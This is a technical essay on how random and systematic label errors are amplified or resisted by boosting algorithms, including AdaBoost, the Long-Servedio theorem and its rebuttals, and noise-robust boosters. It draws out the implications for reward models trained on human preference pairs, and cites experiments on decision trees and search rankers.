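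The effect of limited data depends on the kind of component added. Suppose the first component ranks all of 10,000 pairs correctly, so the pairs that gain weight in the update differ from the rest only in having false labels. If the next component is the best of 1,000 rules unrelated to quality, its weighted error will be about 48 percent by luck, and its vote will be about 0.04, compared with 0.55 for the first component. AdaBoost's vote formula therefore gives some protection against components that find no real pattern, although hundreds of such small votes can still add up. It gives no protection against a component that can memorize individual pairs, because that component reaches a low error on the false labels, receives a large vote, and carries the errors into the finished model.

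Systematic errors are harder to remove because they are easier to learn. Suppose again that a quarter of the labels are false. Half of the false labels are random slips, and the other half come from annotators who prefer a confident wrong answer, the example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A component that always picks the truly better answer has an observed error of 25 percent and gets a vote of 0.55. A component that reproduces the annotators' judgments, including their bias toward confident answers, has an error of 12.5 percent and gets a vote of 0.97. AdaBoost therefore picks the biased component, and the next update lowers the biased labels' share of the total weight from 12.5 to about 7 percent, which makes later components less likely to correct the bias.

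Starting with an unbiased component does not help. Its apparent errors are the slips and the confident wrong answers, and after the update each group holds 25 percent of the weight. The biased component now errs only on the slips, so its weighted error is 25 percent and its vote is 0.55. That vote exactly cancels the first component's correct ranking of the confident wrong answers. One round of boosting has moved an unbiased model halfway toward the annotators' bias, since it no longer ranks either response higher in these pairs.

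*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides good evidence that random label noise hurts an ordinary reward model, but little evidence about the effect of biased annotators. It trained reward models on corrupted graded preference labels and tested them on clean data. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 0.84 without noise and fell gradually as more labels were randomized, reaching 0.53 when all were random. When the labels were shifted systematically, accuracy stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. Random errors therefore seem more harmful than systematic ones in this experiment, but shifting labels along a grading scale can leave the order of two responses intact, whereas an annotator's bias toward confident answers reverses it.

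### When wrong labels fall on hard pairs

The calculation assumed that the component is equally accurate on mislabeled and correctly labeled pairs. Real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, and reward models probably do too. This might reduce the amplification, since the model's predictions would contradict false labels less confidently.

Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with 5 percent false labels and a clean accuracy of 98 percent, and half are hard, with 45 percent false labels and a clean accuracy of 72 percent. The averages are still 25 percent false labels and 85 percent clean accuracy. Compared with a case where every pair has these average rates, the observed error falls from 32.5 to 27 percent, but mislabeled pairs rise from 65 to 68 percent of the apparent errors and from 35 to 39 percent of the weight after one update. When false labels and model errors fall on the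 same pairs, the model's disagreements with false labels and its real mistakes on true labels both become rarer. They fall by the same amount, so whichever was more common becomes a larger share of the apparent errors.

The larger change is that weight shifts toward the hard pairs, which rise from 50 to 62 percent of the total. Within that group, false labels now hold 55 percent of the weight. Under the new weights, the next component does better on the hard pairs if it contradicts the first, even though the first was right on 72 percent of them. Part of this correction is sound, because the first component's single vote applied to easy and hard pairs alike and was much too confident for the hard ones. But a component that overcorrects will reverse rankings that were right.

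Toss-ups are the extreme case. If half of all pairs are toss-ups and the component and the annotators agree perfectly on the rest, a quarter of all pairs still count as errors. After one update, the toss-ups hold two thirds of the weight. This doesn't make the model worse on the toss-ups, since no ranking of them is wrong, but it weakens the training signal by reducing the informative pairs' share of the weight from half to a third.

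In later rounds, false labels on hard pairs are less dangerous than those on easy pairs. As long as the model keeps the margin on a hard pair small, AdaBoost can't give a false label on that pair the huge weight it gives to a label the model confidently rejects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some reason to think that ordinary training still works when the errors fall mostly on hard pairs. Its experiment drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which makes errors most likely on close pairs, and 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts for noiseless labels, with a slightly looser fit. The experiment didn't use boosting, so it can't show whether training a second component on the errors would have worked as well.

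Human labels probably fall between these cases. Some of the contrary labels that Zhang and colleagues examined are on pairs where the model scores one response clearly higher, so the small margins of hard pairs do not limit the rise in the share of wrong labels there.

Independence can also fail because the first component is tested on the same labels it was trained on. If it has fitted some of the false labels, they do not count as errors and gain no weight. The amplification in the next round is then smaller than the table gives, but only because the first component has already learned those false labels. Developers could avoid this by computing each pair's error with a component that was not trained on that pair. Such a component cannot have fitted a random mistake in the pair's label, so its predictions differ from more of the false labels, which then get more weight in the next round.

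## What has been proved about boosting with wrong labels

Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that no convex loss of the usual kind makes boosting safe from random label errors, even if the loss bounds the weights, which have no upper limit in AdaBoost. For each such loss and any flip rate above zero, they built a tiny dataset that boosting learns perfectly from correct labels but gets half wrong when the labels contain random errors. Researchers disagree about the cause of this failure, and whether reward models share it depends on the cause.

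### The Long-Servedio theorem

The theorem concerns losses that depend only on the margin m. Such a loss is a convex potential function if it is convex with a continuous slope, never rises as m grows, slopes downward at m = 0, and approaches zero for large m. AdaBoost's exp(−m) and the Bradley-Terry loss both meet these conditions. A convex potential booster adjusts the votes of a fixed set of components, one at a time, to minimize the total loss on the training examples.

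Choose any convex potential function and any flip rate between 0 and 50 percent. Then there are two components and four examples, two of them identical, for which both of the following hold:

- Some weighted vote of the two components classifies all four examples correctly, with a positive margin.
- If each label is wrong with a probability equal to the flip rate, independently of the others, the booster settles on votes that misclassify two of the four.

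More data would not help, because the theorem already gives the booster true and false labels for every example in their exact proportions.

Long and Servedio wrote about classification, but their construction also works for preference pairs. A component's output on an example is replaced by its score for the better response minus its score for the worse one. A false label reverses the sign of this difference, as it does in classification. The construction has one free parameter, γ, which is 0.05 in the table below. The last column shows the margins that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss when a quarter of the labels are false.

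| Pair | Copies | Margin from component 1 | Margin from component 2 | Margin of the boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| "Puller" | 1 | γ = 0.05 | 5γ = 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | γ = 0.05 | −γ = −0.05 | −0.04 |

The booster uses component 2, even though component 1 ranks every pair correctly, because of the false labels on the large-margin pair. With a quarter of the labels false, the Bradley-Terry loss on any one pair is lowest at a margin of 1.10. A vote of 1.10 for component 1 gives the large-margin pair this margin but gives the other three pairs margins of only 0.055. Raising those three margins to 1.10 would take a vote of 22. Each false label on the large-margin pair would then have a loss of 22, and the average loss on that pair would rise from 0.56 to 5.5.

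Component 1's vote therefore stays close to 1, and the booster can reduce the loss on the other pairs only by using component 2. That component adds five times as much to the puller's margin as it subtracts from each penalizer's. The average loss is lowest, at 0.640, with votes of 1.27 for component 1 and 2.15 for component 2, compared with 0.650 for the best solution that uses component 1 alone. At those votes both penalizers have negative margins, so they are misranked. Minimizing AdaBoost's exponential loss misranks the same two pairs.

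The theorem holds for any flip rate, but the dataset changes with the rate. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the booster misranks the penalizers only if γ is below about 0.076 when 25 percent of labels are false, 0.057 at 10 percent, and 0.0085 at 1 percent. At 1 percent, the misranking in this construction therefore requires component 1's margin to be more than a hundred times larger on one pair than on the others. Because the dataset depends on the flip rate, Long and Servedio leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate a rate that depends on γ. They note that "smooth" boosting algorithms, which limit the weight of any single example, tolerate even maliciously chosen errors at such rates.

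The proof uses components that output any number between −1 and 1, but many real components output only yes or no. Long and Servedio therefore also ran an experiment with 21 yes-or-no features, 4,000 examples and 10 percent false labels, repeated on 100 datasets. A plain majority vote of the features would have disagreed with about 10 percent of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for negative margins. The milder losses helped somewhat, but all three algorithms did much worse than the majority vote.

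### Early stopping and limits on the votes

Developers often stop boosting early or limit the size of the votes to keep a model from fitting every error in its data. The journal version of the proof (Long and Servedio, 2009), which has the same title, covers both precautions.

To show that early stopping doesn't help, they replace the two components with mixtures of the old ones, chosen so that the bad solution needs only one of the new components. The loss falls fastest along that component, so the booster picks it in the first round, gives it the weight that minimizes the loss, and then stops changing, which leaves no earlier, better model to go back to.

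The argument about limited votes is weaker evidence against boosting with noise. It uses two kinds of pair. Component 1 gives the first kind a margin of 2γ and the second kind −γ, while component 2 does the reverse, so equal votes rank both kinds correctly. For any limit on the total vote, Long and Servedio choose γ so small that every possible margin is close to zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line. Raising the margin on one pair then reduces the loss about as much as lowering it equally on another pair increases the loss. The booster therefore gives its whole vote to the component that correctly ranks the slightly more common kind, and it misranks nearly half of the pairs.

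This failure does not require false labels, because the same calculation gives the same votes when every label is correct. It shows that a limit chosen before seeing the data can be too tight, with or without noise. Long and Servedio suspect that a limit adapted to the data wouldn't help either, but they did not prove it.

### The loss or the model?

Many later papers summed up the theorem as "noise defeats convex boosting" and looked for non-convex losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the model causes the failure, not the convex loss. With a flip rate of 25 percent, the best possible prediction gives the true label of every example a probability of 75 percent. This prediction classifies every example correctly and minimizes the usual convex losses. But the model in the construction is a linear separator, a weighted sum of two fixed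 components. It can't give all four examples the same confidence, because component 1's output is twenty times larger on one of them than on the others.

To separate the model from the algorithm, Mansour and colleagues designed a booster called ModaBoost that can build several kinds of model. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a region of the input space, preferably one with many heavily weighted examples.
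2. It trains a component on the weighted examples in that region.
3. It sets the vote so that, under the new weights, the component has no advantage left in the region. AdaBoost's vote follows the same rule.
4. It changes the model's output and the weights only inside the region.

If the region is always the whole space, ModaBoost produces an ordinary weighted sum, which fails within a few rounds on Long and Servedio's data. If each region is one leaf of a decision tree, ModaBoost produces a boosted tree, which finds the best possible prediction after one round with the same convex losses. Nearest-neighbor models also succeed. Changing the loss did not fix the weighted sum, even when Mansour and colleagues used losses that penalize the two kinds of mistake differently.

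The conclusion is right for this dataset, and Mansour and colleagues (2023) repeat it in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*. It contradicts Long and Servedio's result less than the titles suggest, because they had already explained that their proof forces a choice between many low-loss errors and a few high-loss ones, and that a completely flexible model could avoid the choice by assigning the same uncertainty to every prediction. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved more generally that if nothing restricts the model, every standard classification loss leads to the same decisions with uniformly random label errors as without them.

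The four examples are a little too easy for the tree, though, because they all have the same true label, and a tree that always predicts that label gets them all right. A reward model can't give the same answer for every pair, because swapping the two responses must reverse its prediction. It has to find scores for the individual responses.

Both results also assume unlimited data. Mansour and colleagues' proof that random errors can't change a leaf's decision relies on the exact share of each label in the leaf. If 80 percent of the examples in a leaf are truly positive and a quarter of all labels are false, 65 percent still carry a positive label, and the majority is right. With few examples the majority can be wrong. At the same error rate, if all the examples in a leaf have the same true label, the chance of a wrong majority is 25 percent with one example, 10 percent with five and 3 percent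 with eleven. Van Rooyen and colleagues accordingly describe flexibility as a statistical drawback, because a more flexible model needs more data.

### A loss that random errors cannot shift

Van Rooyen and colleagues also looked for a convex loss that would work with a weighted sum. Theirs is the unhinged loss, 1 − m, which keeps falling below zero as the margin grows and so is not a convex potential function. With a flip rate of h, the average loss on a pair with margin m is

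(1 − h)(1 − m) + h(1 + m) = 1 − (1 − 2h)m.

Random label errors make the slope of the unhinged loss less steep, but the same model still has the lowest loss. Up to scaling and a constant, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with this guarantee in general. It has no lowest value, so one has to limit the size of the votes. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that, under a strong enough penalty on large weights, every smooth convex potential function leads to the same solution as the unhinged loss. With the Bradley-Terry loss, for example, such a penalty keeps all margins close to zero, where the factor 1 − σ(m) is about one half, so every pair has nearly the same influence.

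When every example has equal influence, boosting gives no extra weight to false labels or to the model's real mistakes. To show how much this can hurt accuracy, Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, built a dataset that a weighted sum of two components can classify perfectly, but on which the model with the lowest unhinged loss gets half of the examples wrong even with no false labels. Noise makes this model no worse because it is already at chance. They also note that a booster with this loss may choose the same component in every round, because the direction in which the loss falls fastest never changes. The unhinged loss thus prevents label noise amplification by giving up the reweighting that boosting relies on. Long and Servedio acknowledge that it has nevertheless given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

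### Grouping examples by prediction

Boosting can avoid raising the share of false labels by sorting examples into bins according to what the model predicted, instead of reweighting them according to whether the model got them wrong. Kalai and Servedio found this approach before the negative theorem, and Long and Servedio later simplified it under the name MartiBoost.

MartiBoost starts with all examples in one bin and trains a component on them. Examples that the component classifies as negative go into one bin for the next round, and those it classifies as positive go into another. In each later round, every bin gets its own component, and the examples are again grouped by how many positive predictions they have received so far. The finished model classifies an example as positive if at least half of the predictions along its path are positive.

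An example's path depends only on the components' predictions, not on its label. If every label is false with probability h, the expected flip rate is therefore h in every bin of every round. AdaBoost, by contrast, groups examples by whether the prediction agrees with the label, which raises its effective flip rate toward 50 percent.

Long and Servedio report in both versions of their paper that Kalai and Servedio's algorithm is guaranteed to raise clean accuracy to just below 1 − h, where h is the flip rate, and that no booster that treats its components as black boxes can guarantee more. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the guaranteed clean accuracy is just below 75 percent, no better than the labels themselves. When the flip rate is below 25 percent, the guarantee is still enough for the four examples above, because a model that gets more than three of four right must get all four right.

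Long and Servedio proved in *Boosting the Area Under the ROC Curve* (2007) that the limit on classification does not apply to ranking. Each item is either good or bad, and they measure how often a random good item scores higher than a random bad one. Their algorithm, MartiRank, combines components that are only slightly better than chance and can bring this share arbitrarily close to 100 percent at any flip rate below 50 percent. They attribute the difference from classification to class balance. The proof of the classification limit uses a class so rare that false labels outnumber its members, so no one can assemble a balanced training set. MartiRank doesn't need one, because a component that ranks better than chance must tell the two classes apart.

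This is encouraging for reward models, though it doesn't directly apply to them. Developers can list the two responses in a pair in random order, so "the first is better" and "the second is better" are equally common. The proof of the limit, in its present form, therefore doesn't apply to preference pairs. MartiRank's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it covers errors in the class of a single item, while an annotator's mistake affects a comparison between two.

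MartiRank also requires components that do better than chance on the true labels even when trained on noisy ones. A large network that memorizes its training pairs may not meet this condition. MartiRank must also train many components. Round t trains t of them, so ten rounds train 55, each on only part of the data. With 100,000 preference pairs, each of the ten bins in the last round would hold 10,000 pairs on average.

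### When some labels are less reliable than others

All of these guarantees assume that every example has the same flip rate, which isn't true of human labels. In *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) study Massart noise, where the flip rate can vary in any way from example to example as long as it never exceeds a bound η below 50 percent. Neither Kalai and Servedio's algorithm nor earlier boosters for even less predictable errors work under Massart noise without changes.

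Their algorithm gives a weight of 1 to every example whose label disagrees with the current model's prediction, and a weight of exp(−m) to those whose label agrees. These weights alone would raise the effective flip rate as the model grows more confident. The algorithm therefore withholds an example from training, whatever its label, when the size of the model's output on it passes a threshold of about ln((1 − η)/η), beyond which false labels could outweigh true ones. For η = 25 percent, the threshold is 1.10.

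The next component is not trained on withheld examples, and the model might be confidently wrong about them. The algorithm therefore checks how often the model's predictions differ from their labels. If that rate is well above η, the algorithm reduces the model's confidence everywhere, which brings the examples back into training. It stops when it is withholding nearly all examples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the finished model disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate barely above η. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient black-box booster can do better. The lower bound holds even when the average flip rate is far below η, so a small group of very unreliable labels can spoil the guarantee for the whole dataset.

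Preference data contain such a group, because under the Bradley-Terry model annotators mislabel the closest pairs almost half of the time, so no bound below 50 percent covers every pair. If developers could remove all pairs whose true scores differ by less than 1, the bound would be 27 percent, and the theorem would limit errors against the true preferences to about 37 percent. But developers don't know the true scores, and a reward model trained in the ordinary way may well do better than that. Mistakes on near-ties also do little harm, even though they count the same as any others in the theorem's error limit. Shared biases violate the condition more seriously. When most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, the flip rate on that pair is above 50 percent.

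Agnostic boosting makes no assumptions about the labels. It aims to do nearly as well as the best model in some reference class, judged by the recorded labels. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs fewer examples than earlier ones and works with any component that has a non-trivial advantage. It leaves open how to make such an algorithm efficient. In *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) report the first such algorithm that needs close to the smallest possible number of examples and runs in time polynomial in that number when the problem's other parameters are fixed. The previous method took exponential time.

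These guarantees require components that do better than chance on arbitrarily corrupted labels whenever the reference class can, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. The guarantees also measure success against the recorded labels, which is a poor standard when annotators are biased. If most annotators reward confidence, the best model by those labels rewards it too. The standard is sound when errors are purely random, but each extra percentage point of disagreement with the labels then adds 1/(1 − 2h) points of error against the truth, where h is the flip rate. That is 2 points at a flip rate of 25 percent and 5 at 40 percent.

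### How far the negative theorem reaches reward models

The last layer of a deep reward model computes a weighted sum of features, but training also changes those features. How closely a boosted reward model resembles Long and Servedio's setting, where the features are fixed, therefore depends on its components. If a developer freezes a language model and boosts small scoring functions on top of its features, the setting is close to theirs. If every component is a whole network trained afresh, the model is much closer to the flexible models in Mansour and colleagues' reply, but it can also memorize false labels.

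The only restriction on a completely flexible reward model is that it must give each response a single score. Suppose four responses to a prompt are truly ordered A, B, C, D from best to worst. The dataset has 400 comparisons each of A with D, B with C, and C with D, but only 40 of A with B, and a quarter of the labels in each group are false. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when B scores about 0.5 points higher than A. This is because the three large groups each push the gap between their two responses toward 1.10, which would put B 2.20 above D but A only 1.10 above D. With correct labels, a reward model could rank all four properly. The conflict can't arise when each response appears in only one comparison, as is typical of reward-model data, though a network that must score similar responses similarly may face a milder version of it.

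The type of error matters more than either restriction. Suppose the annotators of the four pairs in the table instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true score differences of 4 on the large-margin pair and 0.2 on the others. The flip rates are then 2 percent and 45 percent, and the average is 34 percent, higher than before. But the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at votes of 4 and 0, and the exponential loss at 2 and 0, so both rank every pair correctly. The failure in the theorem came from false labels on the large-margin pair, and such labels are rare when annotators err mainly on close calls. Human annotators only partly fit this description, as Zhang and colleagues' divisive pairs show.

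## Classifiers and rankers trained on deliberately flipped labels

Long and Servedio built their dataset to make boosting fail, so their theorem does not show how much random label errors hurt boosting on ordinary data. Researchers have measured this by flipping a known share of the labels in well-labeled datasets and training on the result. AdaBoost with decision trees loses its advantage at flip rates well below the noise rates of human preference labels. Boosting did much better in other experiments, mainly because they used different components, more rounds or more data.

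### AdaBoost against bagging and randomization

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared three ways of combining trees built by C4.5, a program that splits the training examples on one feature at a time. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Randomization uses all the examples for every tree but picks each split at random from the 20 best. AdaBoost reweights the examples after every tree. Bagging and randomization each combined 200 trees, and AdaBoost combined at most 100.

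With the original labels, AdaBoost did best. Of the 33 datasets, it was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 and significantly less accurate on none. It beat bagging on eight and lost to it on one.

Dietterich then took nine of these datasets and replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. Each cell below gives the number of datasets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, and not significantly different.

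| Flip rate | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| 5% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 / 3 | 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 10% | 2 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 6 / 2 | 1 / 5 / 3 |
| 20% | 3 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 3 | 0 / 5 / 4 |

Flipping 5 percent of the labels reversed AdaBoost's result against bagging. At 20 percent, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets. Bagging did not lose to the single tree at any flip rate, and it beat the tree on four datasets without noise and on seven at 20 percent.

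The individual counts are less certain than they look because Dietterich's significance test, as he warns, finds differences too often. He also chose these nine datasets because at least two of the methods had differed on them. That choice may exaggerate AdaBoost's initial lead, but it can't explain why AdaBoost fell behind once label noise was added.

He also flipped the labels before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test labels contain the same share of errors. With two classes and a flip rate of h, a classifier whose true error is x has a measured error of h + (1 − 2h)x. At 20 percent noise, a real gap of 10 points between two methods is measured as 6, so some real differences were probably counted as ties. Measured gaps also shrink when developers test reward models on held-out human labels. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, the measured gap between two models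 is half the real one.

### Where the weight went

Dietterich also checked whether mislabeled examples gain weight, using the "sick" dataset with 2,800 training examples, 560 of which had flipped labels. Within a few rounds, the mislabeled examples' share of the total weight rose from 20 percent to about half, where it stayed. A mislabeled example then had on average four times the weight of a correctly labeled one. The share of weight on mislabeled examples directly measures the effective flip rate, though here for a classifier rather than a reward model.

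A component with perfect clean accuracy also brings the effective flip rate to one half in a single update. Less accurate trees can bring it there over many rounds, because AdaBoost keeps shifting weight until no available tree does much better than chance on the reweighted data. That includes any tree close to the true rule, so the mislabeled examples must then hold about half of the weight.

The trees trained on these weights were poor. On "sick" with 20 percent noise, many of AdaBoost's trees had test errors near 45 percent, and they agreed with one another barely more often than chance. On another dataset, many were wrong more than half the time. AdaBoost's vote formula still gives a large vote to a tree that has memorized false labels, so it does not filter out such trees.

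Dietterich proposed an explanation for bagging's advantage with noisy labels but did not test it. Each tree's random sample, drawn with replacement, leaves out about 37 percent of the examples on average, so each false label is missing from more than a third of the trees. The trees then make different mistakes, and the vote averages them out. Randomization never leaves an example out, which may be why it did not benefit from noise as bagging did. At a flip rate of 10 percent, randomization did worse than bagging on six of the nine datasets and better on one.

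In a comparison on 23 datasets, boosting's gains depended more on the dataset than on whether the components were decision trees or neural networks, and bagging again withstood noise better than boosting. This comparison is relevant because reward models are neural networks, and the earlier results might depend on decision trees. In further experiments, AdaBoost put high weights on outliers and noisy examples, as well as on examples in regions that were hard to classify.

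### Boosting past a perfect fit

Boosting sometimes increases error even when nobody has flipped any labels. In *Bagging, Boosting, and C4.5*, Quinlan found that boosting made C4.5 less accurate on six of his datasets. The error rose most on a dataset about colic in horses and on iris, a set of flower measurements. In Dietterich's experiment with the original labels, AdaBoost also had a higher error than a single tree on both datasets, though neither difference was significant.

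Label errors may explain some of these cases, but Quinlan noticed another problem. The three species in the iris dataset started with equal total weight, but by the fifth round their weights were very uneven, which biased the next tree for or against whole species. Preference pairs avoid this problem because they have no fixed classes.

The usual explanation for such failures is that the combined model overfits, becoming complex enough to reproduce the errors in its training data. Quinlan tested this explanation by stopping boosting as soon as the combined model classified every training example as labeled, which often took only three rounds. Stopping then improved accuracy on new data for six datasets but reduced it for most of the others and on average. Further rounds therefore usually improved accuracy, even though the model had already fit every false label in the training set.

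This is surprising, because AdaBoost's weighting is a reason to expect harm. Even after the model matches every label, AdaBoost gives the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins, and false labels are usually the hardest to fit. Suppose a fifth of the labels are false, and the margins are 3 on correctly labeled examples and 1 on mislabeled ones. The mislabeled examples then hold 65 percent of the weight. If later rounds double all the margins, they hold 93 percent. AdaBoost can reduce this share only by raising the margins of the mislabeled examples faster than the rest. It pursues a hard margin, which is a wide separation for every training example, even suspicious ones.

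A bounded loss hardly helps at this stage because it limits only the influence of labels that contradict the model's predictions. With logistic weights, the same shares are 59 and 92 percent.

On "sick", the share of the mislabeled examples stayed near half, presumably because new trees kept raising the margins of the false labels. Whether this harms predictions on new examples depends on how far each fitted label's effect spreads.

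### Fitting a false label without spreading it

Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, argue that AdaBoost can fit a false label while changing almost no other predictions. A large tree can isolate a single example in a leaf that covers a tiny region of the input space. The combined model then misclassifies that example but classifies nearly all nearby points correctly. Later trees have different boundaries, so the individual trees' side effects on other predictions tend to average out.

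They tested common advice about noisy data in simulations where they knew the true rule. In the main one, each example has 20 features, five of which determine its class, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. There are only 200 training examples. AdaBoost ran for 1,000 rounds with trees of eight leaves, and Mease and Wyner repeated the experiment 100 times. They then made changes that many statisticians recommended as protection against noise:

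| Change | Average increase in test error | Runs in which the error was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with two leaves instead of eight | 3.1 points | 96 of 100 |
| LogitBoost instead of AdaBoost | 3.1 points | 96 of 100 |
| Each vote reduced to a tenth | 2.1 points | 95 of 100 |
| At least 15 examples in every leaf | 0.5 points | 67 of 100 |

Without label noise, the two-leaf trees were better than the eight-leaf trees in 81 of 100 runs. Noise therefore made larger trees more useful, the opposite of what the overfitting argument predicts. Larger trees also did better under noise in a second simulation with a different true rule.

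The result for LogitBoost contradicts the expectation that its bounded weights make it safer. However, as Mease and Wyner point out, LogitBoost also uses a different method to minimize its loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

In the first simulation, AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees still had an average test error of 24.6 percent, measured against labels that are wrong 10 percent of the time. By the formula for noisy test labels, it misclassifies about 18 percent of new examples under the true rule. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example and so spreads every false label to nearby examples, did much worse, with a measured error of 37.6 percent, or about 35 percent against the true rule. Here, "does not overfit" means only that further rounds did not make AdaBoost worse.

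In a simulation with five features, one of which determined the true class, AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees reproduced all 5,000 training labels, 10 percent of which were false. Its measured error on new examples, whose labels were also noisy, was 10.5 percent, but it contradicted the true rule on less than 1 percent of them.

Mease and Wyner also tested AdaBoost on data where the same class was correct for every input, but 20 percent of the labels were wrong. AdaBoost overfitted in the early rounds and then recovered. After 1,000 rounds its measured error was 20.0 percent, the lowest possible, and in 99 of 100 runs the error was lower than after the first round.

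### When the defense works

Local fitting limits the errors caused by false labels only when there are enough features and examples. When Mease and Wyner repeated the experiment without a pattern using 200 examples and only two features, AdaBoost was wrong on 16 percent of the area, not much less than the nearest-neighbor classifier's 20 percent. In two dimensions, the region a tree cuts out to fit one example takes up a noticeable part of the space, but with more features and examples it becomes negligible.

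The defense worked at a flip rate of 20 percent, so it does not strictly need low noise, but that was on an easy task where a constant answer is correct. Higher flip rates require many more examples near each point. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the majority of five nearby labels is wrong about 10 percent of the time, while at 40 percent it takes about 40 labels to reach the same error rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because AdaBoost does not literally take a majority of nearby labels.

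Dietterich's results are compatible with these findings because the two experiments made different comparisons. Mease and Wyner showed that plain AdaBoost often outperforms versions of boosting that are supposed to be safer, but their simulations did not include bagging. Dietterich showed that AdaBoost performs worse than bagging and often worse than a single tree. His trees were not small, and he used the data to choose whether to prune them, so large trees alone do not prevent AdaBoost from performing worse.

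The number of rounds may explain part of the difference, since Dietterich stopped at 100 trees and Mease and Wyner ran 1,000. If AdaBoost first overfits noise and then recovers, Dietterich may have stopped before the recovery. He had suspected that randomization did poorly in an earlier experiment because it used only 11 trees, but with 200 trees it still did worse than bagging under noise. The two papers don't show whether AdaBoost with 1,000 trees would have caught up on Dietterich's nine datasets.

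Even where local fitting works, it protects only the predicted class, not the probability estimates. The predicted class depends on whether the combined output is above or below zero, and later rounds move the output further from zero without changing its sign. In the main simulation, converting the output to a probability with a standard formula gave estimates that were almost all above 99 or below 1 percent after only ten rounds, although the true probabilities were all 90 or 10 percent.

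This limitation is serious for a reward model because a language model in training responds to the size of the differences between scores as well as to their order. A boosted reward model could rank most pairs correctly and still give a slightly better response a far higher score. Mease and Wyner found that the loss on new data grew in every boosting round while the classifications improved, so a developer who tracks only ranking accuracy would not notice the problem.

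Preference pairs make it harder in one respect to fit a false label locally, because a reward model must change the score of at least one response to do so. If each response appears in only one comparison, the change can stay local. But if response A was mistakenly labeled worse than B and correctly preferred to C and D, lowering A's score enough to fit the mistake may also reverse the other two comparisons. The effect of a false label is therefore less likely to stay local in datasets that compare several responses to the same prompt, though these datasets also provide more correct labels that pull A's score back up.

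### Rankers and the share of wrong pairs

The closest classical test for preference pairs comes from search engines. People label each document as more or less relevant to a query, and a ranker learns to put the relevant ones first. Researchers corrupted the labels in three public collections of search data, at rates from 0 to 50 percent, trained six ranking algorithms on them, and tested the rankings against the original labels. Some of the six algorithms fit a linear score, and others, including RankBoost, add up many simple rankers.

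The same share of wrong document labels had very different effects on the three collections. As that share rose, ranking quality dropped quickly on TD2003 but held steady over a wide range on OHSUMED before it fell. On MSLR-WEB10K, which has 10,000 queries and more than a million documents, several algorithms were hardly affected when 50 percent of the labels were wrong. RankBoost followed the same pattern as the other algorithms that learn from pairs or whole lists, and showed no sign of a special weakness like AdaBoost's in Dietterich's experiment.

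What explains the differences between the collections is the share of wrong pairs, not of wrong documents. A pair here consists of two documents with different labels, and it is wrong if the labels put the less relevant document first. If the two are in truth equally relevant, either order is arbitrary, so the pair counts as half wrong:

share of wrong pairs = (reversed pairs + ½ × pairs that are really ties) / all pairs.

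TD2003 shows how far the two shares can differ. Only 0.8 percent of its documents are relevant to their query. Take 1,000 documents, eight of them relevant, and flip 10 percent of the labels at random. On average, 99 irrelevant documents now carry the label "relevant", compared with only seven that deserve it. The new labels produce about 95,000 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct order | 6,400 |
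| Reversed order | 80 |
| Really a tie | 88,600 |

Although only 10 percent of the documents have wrong labels, 47 percent of the pairs are wrong. If half of the documents had been relevant, 10 percent of the pairs would have been wrong.

Ranking quality changed with the share of wrong pairs in a similar way across the three collections. It was fairly stable at first, then fell quickly after a turning point somewhere between 40 and 50 percent. The calculation for TD2003 suggests that this happens because reversed pairs cancel out most of the correct ones. The correct pairs left over, as a share of all pairs, equal 1 minus twice the share of wrong pairs, which is less than 7 percent when 47 percent of the pairs are wrong.

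Using more relevance levels also kept the share of wrong pairs down. With 40 percent of the document labels wrong, RankBoost lost about 6 percent of its ranking quality on OHSUMED with the original three levels, and about 16 percent when the researchers merged the top two. In a small test with five queries and three annotators, direct comparisons gave fewer wrong pairs than graded labels on four of the queries. This favors collecting preferences for reward models by direct comparison, as developers do.

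A turning point above 40 percent is only limited reassurance for human preference data, even though most estimates of the flip rate in human labels are lower. Most of the wrong pairs on TD2003 are ties, which resemble ambiguous pairs more than mislabeled ones, and a model loses little by ranking a tie in either order. Each document also takes part in many pairs. TD2003 has more than 900 labeled documents per query, so a correct label gives evidence in hundreds of comparisons, but a wrong one corrupts hundreds of pairs at once.

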